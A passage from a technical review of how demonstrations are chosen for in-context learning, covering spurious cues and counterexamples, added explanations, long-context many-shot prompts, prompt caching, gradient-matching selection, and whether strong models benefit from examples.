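| Run of words beside a relative clause | 91 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Prepositional phrase | 89 | 85 | 96 | 100 |
| Clause after a verb such as "believed" | 59 | 78 | 58 | 51 |

GPT-4 used the counterexamples well on the first two types, where it was already strong. On the third type, the answer depends on the verb, because "knew that the students ran" implies that they ran, but "believed that the tourists shouted" doesn't imply that they shouted. GPT-4 answered "not implied" almost every time on this type, replacing one shortcut with another. GPT-3.5 improved by 19 points on the third type but lost a little on the other two.

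Giving only counterexamples had a similar effect in an experiment on gender stereotypes. In WinoBias, the model must decide which of two people a pronoun refers to, and the correct answer either fits a stereotype about occupations or contradicts it. Si and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 three kinds of prompt with 16 demonstrations each. These are the results on the harder type of question, which requires knowledge about the world:

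| Demonstrations | Answer fits the stereotype | Answer contradicts it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fit the stereotype | 93.4 | 42.4 | 51.0 |
| All contradict it | 50.8 | 80.8 | −30.0 |
| Balanced | 89.2 | 81.1 | 8.1 |

The balanced prompt did as well as the prompt with only counterexamples on the stereotype-contradicting questions, and far better on the others. Putting all the counterexamples at the end of the balanced prompt, instead of shuffling the demonstrations, widened the difference to 21.0 points.

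The sentiment experiments by Qiu and colleagues also support using a mixture. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ordinary film reviews fell sharply when all 32 demonstrations were edited sentences, but it was 96.9% with 16 edited and 88.6% with 28. Someone who adds counterexamples should therefore keep enough ordinary examples to show the model what most queries look like.

Embeddings won't reliably separate the edited sentences from their originals. The pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.919, so a selector that ranks by similarity could easily return either one.

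### Adding explanations

He et al. got their best adversarial results by choosing demonstrations at random and adding a short explanation to each. They showed GPT-3.5-turbo one human-written explanation per label and had it write explanations for other labelled examples. The final prompt contained eight examples with these explanations, and the model being tested wrote an explanation along with its answer.

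This raised the average score on the adversarial tests by 8.4 points for GPT-3.5-turbo and 6.5 for Zephyr, and improved both models on SNLI. The result agrees with the earlier finding that explanations were better than disambiguating examples at steering text-davinci-002 towards an intended rule.

The quality of the explanations mattered. Human-written ones helped GPT-3.5-turbo and the open model Mistral, but slightly lowered the average of the other three models tested. Models shown these explanations often just restated the sentences, as in "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her." When GPT-3.5-turbo wrote explanations without human examples, they were long and often inconsistent, and four of the five models did worse with them than with no explanations. Asking for shorter explanations fixed much of this. Swapping explanations between examples lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's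 accuracy below that of a prompt without explanations, so extra text alone can't explain the gain.

The remedy only partly worked on PAWS. GPT-3.5-turbo's score rose from 42.9% to 54.0%, still well below the roughly 69% it would have scored by always answering "no".

The comparison doesn't show that explanations can replace selection, because He and colleagues didn't combine the two. Writing explanations for the whole pool would have cost too much. Someone could retrieve examples first and explain only those, but that would add work for every query.

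Another remedy is to edit the query instead of the demonstrations. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) changes a known shortcut in several ways and combines the model's predictions. For example, a user who suspected that subject matter was a shortcut could test "The film was wonderful" alongside "The soup was wonderful". If the model gave label 1 a probability of 40% for the soup and 90% for the film, the average would be 65%, and the answer would be 1. A model that relied only on subject matter would give 0% and 100%, and the average of 50% would favour neither label. The method substantially reduced reliance on shortcuts without labelled data or access to the model's weights, but the user must already know the shortcut and its possible values.

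### Rewordings are a different test

HANS and PAWS test whether a model changes its answer when the meaning changes but the words stay almost the same. Other robustness tests check whether it keeps its answer when only the wording changes. A selector could improve results on one kind of test without improving them on the other.

In *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) mostly ran the second kind of test. They asked Codex to turn questions into database queries, then added typos, swapped in synonyms, rewrote whole questions or appended distracting text. They define robust accuracy as the share of originally correct answers that stay correct after such a change.

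On a dataset of questions about academic papers, each method chose one set of ten demonstrations to use for every test question. Random choice gave a robust accuracy of 56.0%. Picking one example from each of ten clusters gave 60.2% to 62.6%, depending on how the researchers measured distance, while picking the questions on which Codex was least confident gave 55.3%. Variety helped here, and the sets with the most varied vocabulary did best.

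The results on GeoQuery are less clear. The paper reports a robust accuracy for random choice of 83.2% in one table and 73.2% in another, both with 50 demonstrations. It attributes the difference to separate runs, yet accuracy on the altered questions is identical in both tables. The three clustering methods scored 78.0%, 82.4% and 85.1%, so if the 83.2% figure is right, only one of them beat random choice.

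Zhuo and colleagues also added altered questions to the prompt as demonstrations. On the academic questions, five ordinary examples gave a robust accuracy of 53.1%. Adding altered versions gave between 52.8% and 56.6%. Using ten ordinary examples instead gave 56.0%, about as good as the best result with altered versions.

### Selecting transferable content for agents

Some researchers argue that a selector can avoid spurious cues by design. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, make this case for agents, which solve a task through a series of actions such as searching and clicking. They divide what a demonstration conveys into knowledge that transfers to the new task and details that don't. Their selector aims to minimise

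J(d) = I(d; K) − β I(K; A),

where d is a demonstration, K is its transferable knowledge, A is the agent's next action, and β sets the balance between the two terms. I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The first term penalises retained detail, and the second rewards knowledge that helps to predict the action.

In practice, Wang and colleagues treat the first term as constant, so it doesn't affect the ranking. A small language model describes the transferable knowledge in each demonstration and in the agent's current situation, and the selector compares the descriptions by cosine similarity. This is close to Skill-KNN, except that DICE selects again before every action. Any protection against spurious details depends on the small model leaving them out of its descriptions.

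The table gives success rates for an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles, AlfWorld simulates household chores, and WebShop simulates online shopping.

| Benchmark | Fixed demonstrations | KATE | EPR | DICE, once per task | DICE, before every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 32.1 | 34.7 | 36.5 | 36.3 | 41.4 |
| AlfWorld | 57.5 | 58.2 | 60.3 | 61.2 | 67.9 |
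| WebShop | 28.0 | 30.5 | 30.1 | 31.3 | 35.0 |

When every method selected demonstrations only once, DICE performed about as well as EPR, with a lead of roughly one of 134 tasks on AlfWorld. Most of its advantage came from selecting again at each step, which KATE and EPR didn't do in this comparison, so the results don't show how much the focus on transferable knowledge contributed. DICE made agents more successful, but none of the three benchmarks was built to defeat shortcuts, so the claim that it reduces reliance on spurious cues rests on the theory.

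### Missing tests on recent models

No known study compares selectors on HANS, PAWS or a similar diagnostic set using models from 2025 or 2026. No known study uses such sets to test a selector that searches a pool for disambiguating examples, with a model of any age. The closest evidence comes from Set-BSR's mixed results and the hand-built counterexamples in *DecodingTrust*.

Qiu and colleagues tested 2026 models with distracting demonstrations but did not compare selectors. On hard logic puzzles, they added irrelevant facts to all eight demonstrations and shuffled the premises. These changes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 5.9 points but Gemma-4-31B's by only 1.3. Gemma scored slightly higher with no demonstrations (87.3%) than with the unaltered eight (85.9%).

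Repeating the old tests on such models might reveal little. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-4 scored at least 95% without demonstrations on four of the six types of HANS pair. Both HANS and PAWS have also been public since 2019, so newer models may have been trained on them. A more informative test would use a private labelling rule that can't have been in the model's training data, a pool of demonstrations in which a known cue usually gives the same label as the rule, and test items on which the two give different labels.

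## How the value of selection changes with more examples and stronger models

Most of the experiments so far used between one and 32 demonstrations, partly because early models couldn't read long prompts. GPT-3 accepted only 2,048 tokens, whereas some later models accept millions. A developer can now include hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and sometimes the whole pool, which leaves much less to select.

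### From one demonstration to 1,500

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) compared random choice with BM25, which ranks examples by the words they share with the query. The models were versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. BM25's lead was largest on Banking-77, where the model sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 types. It fell there from 51.5 points with one demonstration to 4.9 with 1,500. In the longest prompts, random choice trailed by no more than five points on any dataset.

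The lead shrinks mainly because random choice catches up. If all 77 labels are equally common, the chance that k random demonstrations include the query's correct label is

1 − (76/77)ᵏ,

which is about 1% for one demonstration, 73% for 100 and almost 100% for 1,500. BM25 also runs out of useful examples. Once it had used every example that shared a word with the query, the researchers filled the remaining places at random.

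When the pool is small, adding more examples to the prompt soon means including mediocre ones. *Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) ranked 20 demonstrations by how much they helped and compared the top ones with those chosen by similarity. The top-ranked ones led by 12.9 points with three demonstrations in the prompt and by 11.8 with five, but by only 0.7 with ten, which was half the pool.

Retrieval still helped with long prompts, however. On Banking-77, the original Llama 2, which reads about 4,000 tokens, scored at best 56.4% with random demonstrations and 93.2% with demonstrations retrieved by BM25. A version adapted to read 80,000 tokens reached 88.1% with random demonstrations and 94.0% with BM25, so a short prompt of retrieved examples beat a very long prompt of random ones.

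Bertsch and colleagues suggest that a model given a long prompt uses attention to retrieve the relevant demonstrations itself. To test this, they let each demonstration attend only to others nearby, while the query could attend to all of them. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model apparently doesn't need to combine all the demonstrations into one general rule. If it mostly retrieves similar ones, a long prompt may not protect it from the copying effect.

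The order of demonstrations mattered less in long prompts, except when demonstrations were grouped by label. Shuffling 1,000 demonstrations changed less than half as many answers as shuffling ten. But on a dataset with 151 labels, grouping 1,169 demonstrations by label lowered accuracy by 25.7 points, so a selector that picks demonstrations one label at a time should shuffle its output.

*Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) found that sophisticated selectors did not significantly outperform random choice across 18 datasets. It concludes that the main difficulty is now collecting enough examples to fill the prompt.

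### Reusing a prompt

Retrieval also prevents a large saving in computation. As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes the keys and values that attention uses, and those for a given token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If many queries share the same opening text, the developer can store its keys and values and reuse them, which is called caching. Changing a demonstration changes the keys and values for everything after it, so the model has to process a retrieved set of demonstrations again for each query, while it can process a fixed set just once.

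Suppose a prompt has n tokens, of which u are new and the rest are cached. Each new token attends to the whole prompt, so the work is roughly u × n. Without caching it is n × n, so caching reduces the work by a factor of n/u.

In *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) combine caching with retrieval. Their prompt starts with a large fixed set of demonstrations, which is cached, followed by the 20 examples most similar to the query and then the query itself. If the query is as long as a demonstration, a prompt with 200 demonstrations has 201 equal parts, and only 21 of them must be processed for each new query. Retrieving all 200 demonstrations would mean processing all 201 parts, about 9.6 times as many. With 50 demonstrations, the ratio is 51/21, or about 2.4. The researchers report roughly the same reductions, tenfold and twofold, which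 they also calculated rather than measured.

A completely fixed prompt would need even less computation. With 200 demonstrations, only the query would be new, so by the same formula it would take 1/21 of the hybrid's computation. The two amounts are not equal, although Golchin and colleagues describe them as similar because both grow in proportion to the stored text.

The experiments tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash on language inference, question types, altered school mathematics and choosing software tools. One version used a random fixed set. The other grouped the test questions into clusters and used pool examples near each cluster's centre, which requires having the test questions in advance. Neither version was consistently better. Both matched full retrieval where retrieval was the best of the older methods, and beat it on language inference and tool choice. On tool choice,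 retrieved examples alone did no better than a prompt with no examples, while random ones helped.

The researchers also tried pools of only 100 examples, small enough to include in full. Filling some of the 100 places with the query's nearest neighbours, even when this repeated examples, raised accuracy by about 3 to 6%. Each test had 150 questions and the best mixture varied, so this result is tentative.

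### Choosing one large set well

If every query gets the same demonstrations, a developer can afford to spend hours choosing them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, look for a small set that would teach a model much the same thing as the whole pool. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a model's adjustable values should change to reduce its error on an example. The method has three steps:

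1. Put a few adjustable embeddings in front of each input to a small language model, and train them on the whole pool for ten rounds while the model's own weights stay fixed.
2. For each example i, compute the gradient for those embeddings before training and after each round, and join the results into one list, gᵢ.
3. Choose the set S of n examples whose average gradient is closest to that of the whole pool, by minimising ‖(1/N) Σ gᵢ − (1/n) Σ gⱼ‖, where the first sum covers all N pool examples and the second covers those in S.

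The last step adds one example at a time, then makes up to 32 swaps that improve the match. For a pool of 50,000 inference examples, the whole process took almost four hours, nearly all of it on eight A100 GPUs.

With 128 demonstrations, the method raised the average score on nine datasets compared with random choice, from 54.0 to 58.9 for Llama3-70B and from 53.2 to 58.1 for Qwen2.5-72B. A large part of this came from MNLI, the inference dataset, without which the average gains fall from nearly five points to 3.6 and 3.1. On five commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the gains were between 1.2 and 2.4 points. Choosing the worst-matching examples often did much worse than random choice, which supports the idea behind the method.

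Zhang and colleagues also tried 1,024 demonstrations with Qwen2.5-72B. BREAK and SMCalFlow, the last two datasets in the table, require the model to turn text into formal steps or commands.

| Demonstrations | MNLI | HellaSwag | BREAK | SMCalFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, random | 61.6 | 86.6 | 36.7 | 38.2 |
| 128, gradient matching | 77.3 | 87.7 | 37.1 | 40.2 |
| 1,024, random | 55.1 | 77.6 | 42.1 | 52.7 |
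| 1,024, gradient matching | 58.9 | 79.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |

On SMCalFlow, adding random examples helped far more than choosing 128 well, but on MNLI, 128 well-chosen examples beat 1,024 by 18 points. More demonstrations can therefore hurt performance, at least with this 2024 model, so a developer should test several example counts before filling the prompt.

Adding four retrieved examples to the fixed 128 improved results on most datasets, which agrees with the results for the Gemini hybrid.

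### What demonstrations add for strong models

A strong model may not need demonstrations for a familiar task. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* examined this on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, mostly with models from 2024. It first found a scoring error in popular evaluation programs, which took the last number in a model's output as its answer to a GSM8K problem. Without demonstrations, models often put the answer in a LaTeX box, as the prompt asked, and the programs could miss it. Demonstrations raised scores partly by getting models to finish in the expected way. They helped even when everything in them was masked except "So the answer is" and the answer format.

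Once the scoring program read the boxed number, demonstrations no longer gave strong models an advantage. Eight demonstrations chosen by similarity, diversity, vote-k or solution complexity performed about the same as or worse than a prompt with no demonstrations. Using better solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 in the demonstrations rarely changed this. Older or very small models, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, still clearly benefited from demonstrations.

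The paper concludes that strong models tend to ignore the demonstrations, partly because replacing half of their words with "XXX" barely affected accuracy. But its error counts suggest that demonstrations did affect the answers. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors without demonstrations and 182 with eight, but only 91 of these errors were on the same problems. So 183 of the 1,319 answers changed between right and wrong when the demonstrations were added, and the changes almost cancelled out. Any change to the prompt might have a similar effect.

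*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also used GSM8K, comparing random demonstrations from the dataset with solutions that each model wrote itself. It also tested starting the model's answer with "Let's think step by step". For prompts with demonstrations, the table shows the best result obtained with between one and 16 demonstrations.

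| Prompt | Mathstral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Dataset solutions | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Model's own solutions | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| No demonstrations, "step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Own solutions written with "step by step" | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, lost almost ten points when its demonstrations used the dataset's solutions. Solutions it had written itself did almost no harm, so the problem was probably the style of the dataset's solutions. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that adapting to another style and format distracts a model that can already reason well. For Qwen, they report a loss of about five points in the text, but only one point with the best prompt in their full results. Llama gained 13 points from the dataset's solutions, but telling it to think step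 by step worked slightly better.

Here too, the scoring method could have reversed the conclusion. When a program looked for answers in the dataset's format, Qwen's accuracy appeared to rise from 3.0% with one demonstration to 81.1% with 16. When the researchers instead asked the model to state its final number, accuracy fell from 86.9% to 84.5% over the same range.

A similar problem affects *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), which tests models on calendar and clock time. GPT-5-nano's score fell from 76.6% with two demonstrations to 67.8% with eight, but the test counted missing answers as wrong, and these rose from 22 to 88. Among the questions the model answered, accuracy rose from about 80% to 82%.

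Some developers of reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before answering, advise against including worked examples in prompts. Wang and colleagues note that DeepSeek evaluates its models without such examples and that OpenAI recommends avoiding them. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, described earlier, models performed worse when given up to three retrieved solutions.

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry problems rose from 66.2% with 16 worked solutions to 73.1% with 128, and it wrote 24% less reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also improved with more solutions, while Llama 3.3-70B, which isn't a reasoning model, sometimes got worse. The order of the solutions mattered more as their number increased, whereas Bertsch and colleagues found that order mattered less in classification. Retrieving similar problems hurt performance, so these gains don't support choosing solutions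 by similarity.

Demonstrations can also show a strong model where one label ends and the next begins. A model can rank reviews correctly by how favourable they are and still assign them the wrong number of stars. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 sorted product reviews into five levels of sentiment, and its accuracy rose from 76.8% without demonstrations to 91.3% with 30.

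*Assessing Readability with LLMs* (2026) found that one example per reading level improved how well models ranked texts by difficulty. Further examples didn't improve the ranking, but they kept making the models better at choosing the exact level. The first example per level raised the rank correlation by 0.080 when models gave a score directly, by 0.063 when the prompt asked them to reason first, and by only 0.016 when they used built-in reasoning.

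### When only the examples state the rule

A mathematics problem already states the task, so these results can't show how useful demonstrations are when they are the model's only source for an unusual rule.

*MatheMagic* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) tested a case closer to this by changing the rules of arithmetic. In one version the plus sign means multiplication, and in another two digits swap meanings. Unless the prompt states the change, the model has to work it out from examples. The table gives accuracy averaged over nine kinds of change.

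| Model | No examples | 8 examples | 512 examples | Rule stated, no examples | Rule and 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 18.9 | 61.4 | 65.2 | 83.5 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 47.2 | 71.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8 | 40.8 | 51.1 | 81.7 | 81.8 |

Ordinary arithmetic gives the right answer about 20% of the time, which explains the first column. Eight examples raised the accuracy of GPT-5, a 2025 model, by more than 50 points, so strong models do use demonstrations when they need them. For the other three models, one sentence stating the rule raised accuracy more than 512 examples did. GPT-5's accuracy was highest with both the rule and examples.

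Many errors came from reverting to ordinary arithmetic, much as older models kept following sentiment when the user wanted another rule. Training on mathematics seemed to strengthen this tendency. With 64 examples, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.7%, while the version specialised in mathematics scored 20.4%, about the score that ordinary arithmetic would give.

O'Brien and colleagues generated the examples at random, so their results don't show how much selection could add. Selection could plausibly help a lot with small sets. For example, if the digits 2 and 8 have swapped meanings, "10 + 3 = 13" fits both the new rule and ordinary arithmetic, so it doesn't reveal the change. The researchers acknowledge that several rules may fit even a large set of examples.

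### Cues that run through the whole pool

Adding demonstrations makes an irrelevant feature less likely to predict all the labels by chance. Suppose a feature has two equally common values and is unrelated to the label. The chance that it predicts all k labels, in one direction or the other, is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is one in eight for four demonstrations and one in 32,768 for 16.

Neither more examples nor better selection helps when a cue matches the label throughout the pool. If the pool contains only praise for films and complaints about restaurants, even a thousand examples leave the odds between "positive" and "about a film" unchanged, as the Bayesian formula showed earlier. A selector can't find a disambiguating example because the pool has none, so the developer has to add one or state the rule in the prompt.

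No known study shows that using many demonstrations removes the effect of a cue present throughout the pool. In Tang and colleagues' tests, the harm from a planted cue generally shrank as the number of demonstrations rose from two to eight, so extra examples may sometimes strengthen a model's existing preference for the intended task. But this result may not hold for hundreds of demonstrations, and that preference would not help if the user wanted an unusual rule.

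Evidence from training suggests that having many examples isn't enough. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used about 4,000 restaurant reviews, keeping only positive ones that mentioned ambiance and negative ones that didn't. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance came up. This was fine-tuning rather than prompting, but the examples had the same flaw.

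If the pool has a few counterexamples, a longer prompt is more likely to include them. When 2% of a large pool contradicts the cue, 16 random demonstrations have a 72% chance of containing no counterexample, and 128 have about an 8% chance. A random sample of 1,500 would contain about 30 counterexamples, which by the Bayesian formula would be more than enough to identify the intended rule.

A real model might still follow the cue, because random choice increases the supporting examples by the same factor as the counterexamples. Among 1,500 reviews drawn in the proportions of the 100-review example, about 735 would criticise restaurants and 15 would praise them. If the model answers "The soup was wonderful" by looking up similar demonstrations, most of those it finds could easily be complaints.

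The proportion of counterexamples did matter in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), which trained an agent by reinforcement learning. Questions with a formatting tag often required a search tool. The agent clearly learned to search whenever it saw the tag if at least 80% of the tagged training questions required a search, but mostly didn't learn this at 70% or below. The paper leaves open whether this threshold applies to other cues, and the threshold may not apply to prompts at all.

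Gradient matching would probably preserve such a cue, since it selects demonstrations whose average effect matches the pool's. To weaken the cue, a selector would have to include a higher proportion of counterexamples than the pool contains.
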